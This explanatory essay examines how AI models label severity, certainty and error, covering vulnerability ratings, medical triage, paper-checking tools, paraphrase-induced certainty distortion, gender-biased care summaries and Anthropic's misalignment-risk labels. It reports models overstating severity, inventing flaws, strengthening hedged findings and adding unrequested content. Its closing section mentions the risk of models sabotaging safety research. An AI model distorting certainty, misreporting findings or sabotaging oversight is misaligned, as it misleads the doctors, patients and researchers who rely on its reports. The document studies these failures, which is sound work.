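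The 88% is probably too favourable. In May 2026, Anthropic reported on 1,587 confirmed vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers agreed that 1,094 of them, or 69%, were high or critical. The equivalent share in the November table is 96%. The models may have improved, but the table also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers, and Anthropic prioritises critical and high ones. Findings that a firm downgraded may therefore have been less likely to appear in the table. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Claude's level is recorded before any outside review. This prevents Claude from copying the firms' levels, but Claude's level could have influenced theirs if they saw it first.

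*Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a small comparison by the security company Echo in which agreement was much lower. Echo compared Mythos Preview's severity levels for 27 published vulnerabilities with those from maintainers and independent scorers. The levels differed for 14, and Mythos Preview's was too high for 13 of these. The maintainers and scorers agreed with only one of its eight "critical" ratings. It had rated a flaw in the program Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential.

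Maintainers know how people install and use their software, which is hard to learn from the code. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why the firms' severity levels tend to be lower than Claude's. So a model that reads only code lacks relevant information, as does one that reads an incomplete report, and it too seems to choose a higher level when the severity is uncertain.

A model's severity rating may also depend on the rest of its input. The review *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) mentions a study of batches of vulnerabilities in which severity judgments shifted with the product and the other reports in the batch. A flaw can be more severe in one product than in another, but its rating should not depend on the other reports.

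### The same patient, ten times

To test whether models give the same level each time, researchers in emergency medicine have given them the same patient cases repeatedly and asked how urgently each patient needs care, a decision known as triage. Comparing a model's levels with people's doesn't show whether the model is consistent.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 rate the urgency of 50 invented telephone calls on a five-level scale, ten times each. It gave the same level all ten times for 80% of the calls. Agreement between runs had a kappa of 0.89, but agreement with the correct levels averaged only 0.54. The model gave twelve of the calls a wrong level in every run. Asking it again would have caught few of these mistakes, and the repeated answers might have made a reader more confident in the wrong levels.

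Most of the errors were recommendations for care that was too urgent. On a larger set of 566 calls with 14 possible recommendations, GPT-5.2 was too urgent for 44% and not urgent enough for 10%. A correct answer was one that matched the written guidelines nurses use, which the model had not seen. When the model only answered the guidelines' questions and a fixed rule chose the recommendation, the share of calls rated too urgent fell to 2%.

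Newer models were fairly consistent on an easier task. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 50 invented cases three times each. The models answered freely, and two urologists sorted each answer by whether it recommended the emergency department, a routine appointment or observation at home. The share of cases that got the same recommendation all three times ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 96% for a Chinese health assistant, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 94%. All six models recognised at least 93% of the emergencies. They had more trouble with the mildest cases, and the weakest model recognised only about half of the patients who could safely stay at home.

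But models sometimes underrate urgency. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), five models rarely used the most urgent level of a five-level scale. Gemini 3 Flash gave it to 1.6% of patients, when the correct share was 16.8%, and placed most of the others who needed it one level too low. Real hospital records seem harder for models than invented cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 patients, and the best model chose the same level as the physicians only 61.7% of the time.

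How a case is described may help explain whether models rate its severity too low or too high. Cai and colleagues describe 960 tests that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran on ChatGPT Health, which underrated 51.6% of emergencies. When relatives or friends in the description played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases mostly shifted towards less urgent care. People who report software flaws for money have an incentive to exaggerate them, and models tended to overrate the severity of the flaws they reported.

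## What has an AI reviewer established when it writes "error"?

A reviewer who assigns a severity level assumes that something is wrong. To call something an "error", the reviewer needs a standard, a departure from that standard, and good reason to reject the innocent explanations. The drug trial has 412 patients in the text and 421 in the table, but "error" is the wrong label if nine people left early.

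An AI reviewer can go wrong on any of these requirements. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes false alarms from an AI checker for machine-learning papers. One paper precisely defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z was not one, probably because other papers use the letter differently. It had treated a habit of the field as a standard. Another paper correctly gave a rate of 1/√n, but the software that converted the PDF to text lost the square root. The checker flagged the resulting 1/n, a departure that was in its copy of the text and not in the paper.

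Code offers an example of a missed innocent explanation. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had Claude models look for vulnerabilities in a small program that builds a database command from whatever a user types. This usually allows SQL injection, an attack in which the user inserts their own commands, and the models reported it in all 25 runs. But there is no database to attack, because the function that receives the command only prints it and returns an empty list.

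Experts sometimes don't accept the standard an AI reviewer uses to call something an error. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports the astrophysicist Paul Torrey's assessment of a few of them. The first concerned a paper's claim that its simulated galaxies match observations. Torrey thought this claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and he objected that the audit's corrected version relied on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid doing. A generous claim may deserve criticism without being an error. Torrey looked at too few items to show what share of the 872 findings are wrong.

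*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports "discrepancies" rather than "errors". The system it describes reran the published code behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%). A discrepancy could come from the economists' mistake or from the system misunderstanding their code. Calling it an error would have blamed the economists without ruling out the second explanation.

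### "Objective mistakes" in 2,500 papers

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker in which one GPT-5 reviewer searched for mistakes and a second tried to remove false positives. They ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal, and it flagged an average of 4.66 "objective mistakes" per paper. They defined these as mistakes with a clear right-or-wrong answer, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid proof or a contradiction between text and table. They excluded issues such as novelty, experimental design and writing quality.

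This definition makes an allegation checkable, but someone still has to check it. The researchers divided 60 papers among themselves, examined all 316 alleged mistakes in them and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. That figure is the checker's precision, meaning the share of its allegations that are true. The other 16.8% are false, which implies

4.66 × (1 − 0.832) ≈ 0.78

wrongly alleged mistakes per paper, or nearly 2,000 across the whole set. The estimate is rough. All 60 papers came from those in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, so its precision may differ elsewhere, and the people judging the checker had also developed it.

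Yet the papers may contain more than 4.66 mistakes each on average. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. If it found 60% of the real mistakes in every paper, and 83.2% of the items it flagged were real mistakes, the average paper would contain 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 real mistakes. Published papers may therefore contain several mistakes each even though about one in six of the flagged items is not a mistake. Bianchi and colleagues advise readers to treat each flagged item as a potential mistake until an expert has verified it, but their abstract gives the yearly averages simply as "mistakes per paper".

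Many of the confirmed mistakes are small. In one paper, the text gives 500 optimization steps and a table gives 1,000, which both the checker and the human reviewer called minor. In another, a single invalid step undermines three of the four main theoretical results. The checker and the human reviewers each classified the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive or minor, and they agreed on 225 (a kappa of about 0.66). That is decent agreement, but the 38 disagreements show that how much a mistake matters is still a matter of judgment after the "objective" work of confirming it.

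The number of errors also depends on how serious a problem must be to count as one. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports results from an AI search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics papers. It labels a counterexample "edge" if the claim's intent is clear but the literal wording leaves a gap, "minor" if a simple repair is enough, and "major" if a central claim needs reworking. The same papers have three different error rates, depending on whether "error" covers only major counterexamples, major and minor ones, or all three categories.

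| What counts as an error | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any counterexample | 64% | 39% |
| Only "minor" and "major" | 36% | 18% |
| Only "major" | 6% | 1% |

One could truthfully report that 64% of the older papers contain a false statement or that 6% contain a serious error. The newer papers had lower rates under every definition of error, perhaps because many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them. However, the "major" figure for the newer papers is based on only two papers.

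False alarms were a problem for earlier projects too. The Black Spatula Project is named after a study of black plastic kitchen utensils that alarmed the public partly because of a calculation error. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the project used models such as OpenAI's o1 to analyse about 500 papers and had a false-alarm rate of around 10%. The article doesn't specify whether this is a share of papers or of alleged errors. The project's founder, Steve Newman, said the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the results.

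One mathematician had better results when he used AI to check a few dozen published papers (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026, *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*). It flagged a mistake in five, including one of his own, and all five mistakes were real. This is encouraging, but a checker with 83% precision would also get all five right about 40% of the time.

### Finding errors without inventing them

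To measure precision, someone has to examine every allegation. Recall, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, is easier to measure because researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to create 713 test cases, each a machine-learning paper with an inserted error that invalidates a central claim. Five models, including some that had inserted errors, then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten included the planted error only 39.1% of the time, and its top three only 19.2%.

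Newer models are far better at finding errors in papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, wrote a codebook of errors that can occur in studies of public policy and tested models against it. On papers with a single error each, recall rose from around 30% for the first reasoning models to 99% for Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report, describes a similar test on papers about clinical trials. Human reviewers found about 27% of the methodological errors, while 15 models found between 53% and 99%, with Claude Opus 5.5 finding the most.

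A recall of 99% means that the model misses very few of the errors the researchers were looking for. It doesn't measure how often the model alleges errors that don't exist. A reviewer that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall, and a top-ten list in *FLAWS* that contains the planted error may also contain nine sound passages. The model's own confidence doesn't solve the problem, since Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found confidence scores too poorly calibrated to show when a human can skip the check.

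Researchers also differ in what they plant or collect as "errors". *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* includes only errors serious enough to have prompted a published correction or retraction, while Bianchi and colleagues include typos in equations. Readers can therefore infer little from a model's score on one test about what its "error" labels mean on the other.

### "Consistent?" or "error?"

A model's answer might also depend on which word it has to use. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, tested this with reports on scans that show cancer doctors where a tumour is and how active it is. Each report has a section of detailed findings and a short conclusion. The researchers made 8,500 altered versions of 3,000 real reports, each with a wrong conclusion, for example by changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe".

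Both versions of the prompt asked whether the conclusion was consistent with the findings. The models had to mark "consistent" as true or false in one version and "error" as true or false in the other. The table shows how often the models flagged the unaltered reports (false alarms) and the altered ones (errors caught).

| Model | False alarms, "consistent" | False alarms, "error" | Errors caught, "consistent" | Errors caught, "error" |
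|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.1% | 25.9% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.8% | 19.1% | 87.9% | 86.9% |

With "error", Gemma wrongly flagged about 230 more of the 3,000 sound reports and Llama about 270 more. Both caught only slightly more real errors, so their answers got worse on balance. Qwen's answers hardly changed.

However, the cause may be the answer each version required rather than the word "error". A sound report called for "true" in one version and "false" in the other, and a model may tend to give one of these answers regardless of the report. The models were sensitive to irrelevant details. Changing only the order in which a simpler prompt listed the two answers raised Gemma's false alarms from 16.3% to 71.1%. A better test would replace "error" with "discrepancy" or "concern" and keep everything else the same.

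False alarms matter more in practice than on this test, in which three-quarters of the reports contained an error. Warr and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists make errors in about 3 to 5% of their interpretations. Llama did best when prompted to flag only clear errors, catching 84.6% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 14.2%. If 40 of 1,000 reports contained an error, it would flag about 34 of those 40 and 136 of the other 960, so only about one in five flagged reports would contain an error. For a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, the share would be about 40%. Some of the false alarms in the study may have been real errors in the original reports, which the researchers assumed to be sound.

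### Asking again

Running a reviewer again is a simple way to look for unreliable findings. Tal and colleagues gave five Claude configurations the same ten small JavaScript programs five times each. They work for Snyk, which sells a security scanner, and used that scanner's findings as the reference set. When a model reported something in the reference set, it usually did so every time, and 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings outside the reference set, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

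The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. A model got credit for a reference finding if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong place in the program, but findings outside the set counted as the same across runs only if the file and line matched too. Results also varied a lot between configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting produced five findings outside the set, all of which appeared in at least two runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

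Neither a finding's absence from Snyk's set nor its repetition across runs shows whether it is true. All 25 runs reported the imaginary SQL injection in the program without a database. All 25 also reported SQL injection in a different program, where Snyk's scanner had not reported it, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right in that case. Because every run reported both, telling them apart required reading the code.

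*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, shows the same instability on a larger scale. GPT-5 mini examined the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, a software library for handling images, ten times. The totals were fairly consistent, at 125 to 147 vulnerable locations per run, but the locations themselves varied. Of the 243 different locations reported across the ten runs, only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one.

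The model nevertheless gave 93.1% of the 8,115 places the same verdict in every run, because it consistently dismissed most of them. It was far less consistent about which places it called vulnerable, the label that prompts programmers to make a fix.

Wu and colleagues ran the code to find out which reports were right. In 14 other projects, the system's first stage reported 2,933 vulnerabilities, and a later stage reached a decision on 2,125 of them. It rejected 1,099 of those 2,125 (52%) as not a bug or not exploitable. For 644 it obtained evidence from the running program, such as a crash, and for the other 382 it had only an argument that an attacker could reach the flaw. The system hadn't yet tested the remaining 808, and Wu and colleagues rightly keep these apart from the rejected ones. A first-stage report therefore established that a place in the code deserved a test, but not that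 it contained an exploitable flaw.

### Correction, expression of concern and retraction

Scientific journals have long had to decide how strongly to word a public notice about a flawed paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, distinguishes three kinds of notice. A correction is for an otherwise reliable paper with a small part that is wrong. A retraction is for a paper whose findings are clearly unreliable, whether because of an honest major error or fabricated data. Editors can publish an expression of concern when the evidence is inconclusive, or when an investigation is likely to take a long time and readers need a warning in the meantime.

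Journals publish an expression of concern when the editors don't yet know whether something is wrong, not when they have found a small error. Corrections and retractions are both for known problems, and the choice between them depends on how much of the paper is affected. If the drug trial's raw data show that 412 is right and 421 is a typing mistake that affected nothing else, the journal should publish a correction. If the researchers can't produce their data, an expression of concern may be appropriate. If they invented patients, the journal should retract the paper.

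A retraction doesn't by itself imply misconduct, since COPE regards it as a way to correct the literature and not as a punishment. An AI reviewer that writes "error" has at most shown that something is wrong. Someone still has to find out how far the problem extends and, if the notice is to mention anyone's conduct, how it arose.

### Which mistake does more harm?

Suppose that a reviewer has to choose between "error" and "concern" and that the probability of a real error is p. Let F be the harm of calling something an error when it is not, and S the harm of softening a real error to a "concern". If the other two outcomes do no harm, "error" is the better choice when

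(1 − p) × F < p × S

With the 83.2% precision of Bianchi and colleagues' checker, this holds if F is less than about five times S. If only one alarm in five is right, as in the radiology example, F must be less than a quarter of S.

A false "error" wastes experts' time and can damage a researcher's reputation, particularly among readers who never see the evidence. Durrett complains that the astrophysics audit left humans fixing the AI's errors rather than the AI fixing theirs. Calling a real error a "concern" also does harm, though the harm is harder to notice. If a reviewer had used that word for the invalid step that undermines three of a paper's four main results, other researchers might have kept building on those results.

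A false accusation is also more likely to be noticed than an overly mild label, because the accused have good reason to object, while hardly anyone complains that a reviewer was too gentle. This is an argument against always choosing the milder word, but it is weaker when a model makes hundreds of accusations at once, since a few experts can't answer them all and some of the accused may never hear of them.

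How sure a model should be before it writes "error" depends partly on who receives the report. If it privately tells researchers that their draft contains an error, a false alarm may waste ten minutes of their time, whereas a missed mistake could end up in print. Heise online describes a public list of flawed papers by YesNoError, a project that analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months and named those in which its tool had found errors, although humans had yet to check most of them. A checker that is right 83% of the time is good enough for a private note, but its unchecked allegations don't belong on a public list.

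## What happens to certainty and severity words when a model rewrites a report?

People often have a model paraphrase, simplify or summarise a report before anyone reads it, and this can change the labels a reviewer chose. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist wrote that extra empty space behind the breastbone might be due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other possible causes. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had listed as one possible cause.

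Belem and colleagues call this certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. A paraphrase can be true and still distort certainty. If the patient does have COPD, the paraphrase is accurate but misrepresents how sure the radiologist was.

### Measuring the change

If c stands for how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change is

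δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero.

Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly, because scoring each text separately and subtracting worked badly. One existing program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers labelled the texts A and B without indicating which was the original, and the model chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then compared them again in the opposite order. If both answers favoured the same text but one was stronger, the milder answer counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as unchanged.

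To check these answers, 129 people each compared 20 of 240 pairs, so every pair received about 11 ratings. Agreement among the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, on the same scale as kappa. GPT-5.4 mini's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's.

The model can therefore reasonably replace a single human rater, but single raters are not very reliable at this task. The measure roughly predicts how a group of readers would compare two texts on average. An individual reader may notice no change where the measure shows one, or may think the certainty moved the other way.

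People agree much better about hedges that differ clearly. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) showed six doctors 50 pairs of hedging phrases and had them choose the phrase in each pair that conveyed more certainty that a finding was present. The doctors' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72. The researchers drew the pairs at random from a list that ran from "most likely" to "less likely", so the phrases in many pairs probably differed clearly in certainty. A paraphrase is often so close to its original that it is hard to tell whether the certainty changed at all.

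GPT-5.4 mini had trouble with that question too. In an early test, it caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, but it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs written to express equal certainty. A measured distortion rate of 12% could therefore be mostly false alarms, but a rate of 75% is too high for that.

### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

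Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased the scientific sentences or rewrote them for the *New York Times*, and paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

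| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Distortion "affects up to 75%" of outputs, according to the paper's abstract, but most of these changes were slight. Counting only outputs that were "clearly" more or less certain, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The same measure found changes, slight ones included, in 23.9% of human-written news sentences about the same findings. This suggests that models change certainty more than journalists do, although the journalists worked from different instructions and may have known more about the research.

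Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it in X-ray sentences. In scientific sentences, Llama and GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often. The full-sized GPT-5.4 tended towards caution when rewriting news, making 15.1% of sentences sound more certain and, by subtraction, 31% less certain.

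Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news sentences, well below Haiku's 74.8%, but the two were close on paraphrased X-ray sentences (27.4% for Opus and 29.1% for Haiku).

Shortening explains some of the rise in certainty, because dropping "may" saves a word. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised the certainty in about half of them. In the scientific sentences, they found no meaningful correlation between a model's opinion of a claim and the change in the claim's certainty, although ChatGPT's contrasting headlines about climate change and vaccines suggest that a model strengthens the claims it agrees with.

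Lowering certainty can also mislead readers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model weakens, corrects or avoids a false or controversial claim when it summarises a document, and treats any of these as unfaithful. This is the right standard for a summary, because someone who wants to know what a report concluded needs to see the conclusion stated with its original certainty, even if it is wrong. The model can add its objection separately.

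### Five paraphrases in a row

A report may go through several rewrites before it reaches a reader. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. They compared every version with the original.

With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising with each round. Haiku made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain barely changed for any model. One radiologist wrote that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present" and finally "are present". The first change is hardly a mistake, but a doctor reading the final version would think the fluid had been confirmed.

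X-ray sentences may be more vulnerable because they contain about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, giving a model more chances to weaken one. Belem and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Making each new version from the original report rather than the previous rewrite is a sensible precaution.

When models rewrote the findings section of whole X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of sentences. This is more reassuring than the table, partly because most sentences in such a report are plain descriptions with little uncertainty to lose. But a report has several sentences. If it has six, and a model changes each with a probability of 3.4% (Haiku's rate), the probability that at least one changes is

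1 − 0.966⁶ ≈ 0.19

so about one report in five would contain a change. This assumes that the changes are independent, and Belem and colleagues did not check the whole-report measure against human ratings.

### Instructions and settings

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the original certainty. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their prompts for scientific sentences, asking the model to preserve the meaning, not make things up, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these three instructions reduced the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

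The instruction about certainty removed most of the average increase in certainty, but only by making increases and decreases about equally common. About 40% of the sentences still sounded either more certain or less certain than the original, so anyone who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the instruction had solved the problem.

Belem and colleagues also made the models always choose the most probable token instead of picking partly at random. Distortion increased by 9 to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty, so randomness in word choice does not explain the shift in that direction.

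### Summaries for patients

Patients increasingly read their own radiology reports, and models can translate these into plain language. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, tested whether six models preserve details by altering words in 300 CT and MRI reports and checking whether the summaries changed accordingly. In one report, they changed "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall to "severe", and "no evidence" of inflammation to "cannot exclude". A faithful summary of the altered report should describe the thickening as severe and inflammation as possible.

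The table shows how often the summaries from two of the models failed to reflect a changed word.

| Kind of word changed | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

Both models were much better at naming the disease than at conveying how sure the radiologist was or how bad the finding looked. The miss rates may be somewhat too high because of how they were measured. Another model, GPT-5, listed the differences it found between the summaries of the original and altered reports, and a program searched that list for the changed words. If a summary used "large" for "substantial", the program could count a miss even though the patient got the right message.

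Paschali and colleagues also had GPT-5 score each summary separately for facts and certainty. After the word changes, GPT-5 mini's summaries passed both tests about 85% of the time. The two tests overlap by design, because a summary passed the factual test only if it preserved each finding's condition, location, severity and certainty. A summary that turned "possible" into "definite" should therefore fail both. But when the researchers deleted findings instead of changing words, GPT-5 mini passed the factual test about 95% of the time and the certainty test about 90%. Some summaries must have passed the factual test and failed the certainty test, so GPT-5 either applied the definition loosely or applied the two tests to different statements.

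Two radiologists scored 105 of the summaries to check GPT-5's judgments. Their agreement on whether a summary preserved certainty had a macro-F1 of 0.50. For a yes-or-no question, macro-F1 is the average of two overlaps, one for "yes" and one for "no". The overlap for "yes" is

2 × (summaries to which both said yes) / (yeses from the first + yeses from the second)

Suppose each radiologist said yes to a share p of the summaries at random. Both would say yes to a share p², so their overlap on "yes" would be 2p²/2p = p. Their overlap on "no" would be 1 − p, so the average of the two would always be 0.5. Paschali and colleagues call the radiologists' overall agreement of 0.53 moderate, but on certainty the radiologists agreed no more than they would have by guessing. GPT-5's agreement with them was hardly higher, at 0.52 to 0.54.

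The certainty scores therefore have little support from human judgment. The two radiologists evidently used different thresholds for deciding whether a plain-language summary preserves certainty.

Summaries can also contain judgments that the report never made. At least two of the three assessors (the radiologists and GPT-5) found invented content in 66 of the 105 summaries, all written by GPT-5 mini. Of the 100 additions they found, 45 were recommendations for follow-up care, 12 were words about confidence, 9 were descriptions of a finding, only two were diseases and none were body parts.

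### The same needs, described for a man and a woman

A summary can also make a problem sound more or less severe because of a detail that should not matter, such as the person's gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 swapped the person's gender in each description, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example, but keeping the needs the same. Rickman excluded texts that would not make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits.

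An early seven-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma described men's needs more directly. The table shows how often some words appeared in its summaries.

| Word | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "require" | 1,845 | 1,498 |
| "despite" | 478 | 753 |
| "text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

Gemma often used "despite" to say that a woman was managing well despite her limitations. "Text" was so common because Gemma tended to begin women's summaries by saying what the text describes, and men's by describing the man. In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man with diabetes, dementia and a thyroid condition had a "complex medical history", and that a woman with the same three conditions had a "medical history". In another, it named a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but called the woman's conditions "health complications".

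None of these phrases is false, so someone checking only the facts would accept both summaries in each pair. But "complex" is a judgment about severity, and care managers allocate services by need. A manager who compared the two summaries might well visit the man first. Rickman did not test whether the summaries change care workers' decisions.

These examples show a larger difference than average. Across all the summaries, Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and about 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. A model writes a slightly different summary each time, so a single pair is weak evidence, but the pattern appeared again in about 400 invented case notes.

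Meta's Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, topics or individual words. It had also prepared the swapped texts, so it was summarising its own prose, but it isn't obvious why that would remove a gender difference. The contrast with Gemma shows that even small models can avoid the problem.

Both models date from 2024, and later tests have mostly measured decisions, not the wording of summaries. *DeVisE* (2025) changed patients' race and gender in hospital notes and asked models to predict how long each patient would stay. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed their predictions the most, while Qwen 2.5 72B and a DeepSeek model changed theirs the least. *EQUITRIAGE* made similar swaps in emergency triage, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) did so for ratings of pain. A model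 could pass all of these tests and still call one patient's history "complex" but not another's.

### From "was" to "is"

A summary can also exaggerate a finding by making it apply to more people, even if no word for certainty or severity changes. In a trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The trial's conclusion was about two doses and a limited period, and it did not call the drug safe.

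*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or their abstracts. It looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: claims about a whole category of people or things, claims in the present tense, and recommendations. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these. After a simple request for a summary, the number of summaries that did was 89 for Llama 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude models did best overall, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

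The measure mostly detects a change of tense. In every test reported in detail for the older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. Recommendations and claims about whole categories are normally in the present tense too, which explains the match. Many of the changes may therefore be as small as "did not increase" becoming "does not increase", which some readers would hardly notice. But with a simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo also made a more serious change in 51 of 200 summaries, turning a claim about specific people into one about a whole category.

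Models also did worse than experts at the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared several models' summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts were writing for other doctors, so the models might have compared better with a university press office.

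Most models drew broad conclusions more often when instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies. The number of summaries with such conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions that Belem and colleagues used did reduce distortion, so the effect probably depends on the wording of the instruction and on the model.

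The two studies also had different results on randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when models chose words with as little randomness as possible, and they recommend that setting. Belem and colleagues found that nearly the same setting increased certainty distortion. The studies used mostly different models and measured different things, so a setting that keeps a finding in the past tense might also remove its hedges. Neither result justifies preferring one setting for every report.

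*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that two leading models may overgeneralise in summaries because they interpret statements about whole categories, such as "parental warmth is protective", more broadly than scientists intend. The paper did not repeat the summary test on newer models. The closest newer evidence is a test by Belem and colleagues on 500 academic abstracts, in which five models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest imbalance, although earlier Claude models had done best at keeping conclusions narrow.

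## What does "very low risk" mean in an AI developer's safety report?

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its Claude models could cause a catastrophe, and sums up each assessment in a word or two, such as "very low" or "low". One of the risks is misalignment, roughly meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic qualified its label for this risk in several ways, corrected it once and finally changed it.

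### One label over eleven months

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announced a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) says "not completely negligible" instead. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* described the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. By April, the company was assessing a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the risk as still very low, but higher than for previous models.

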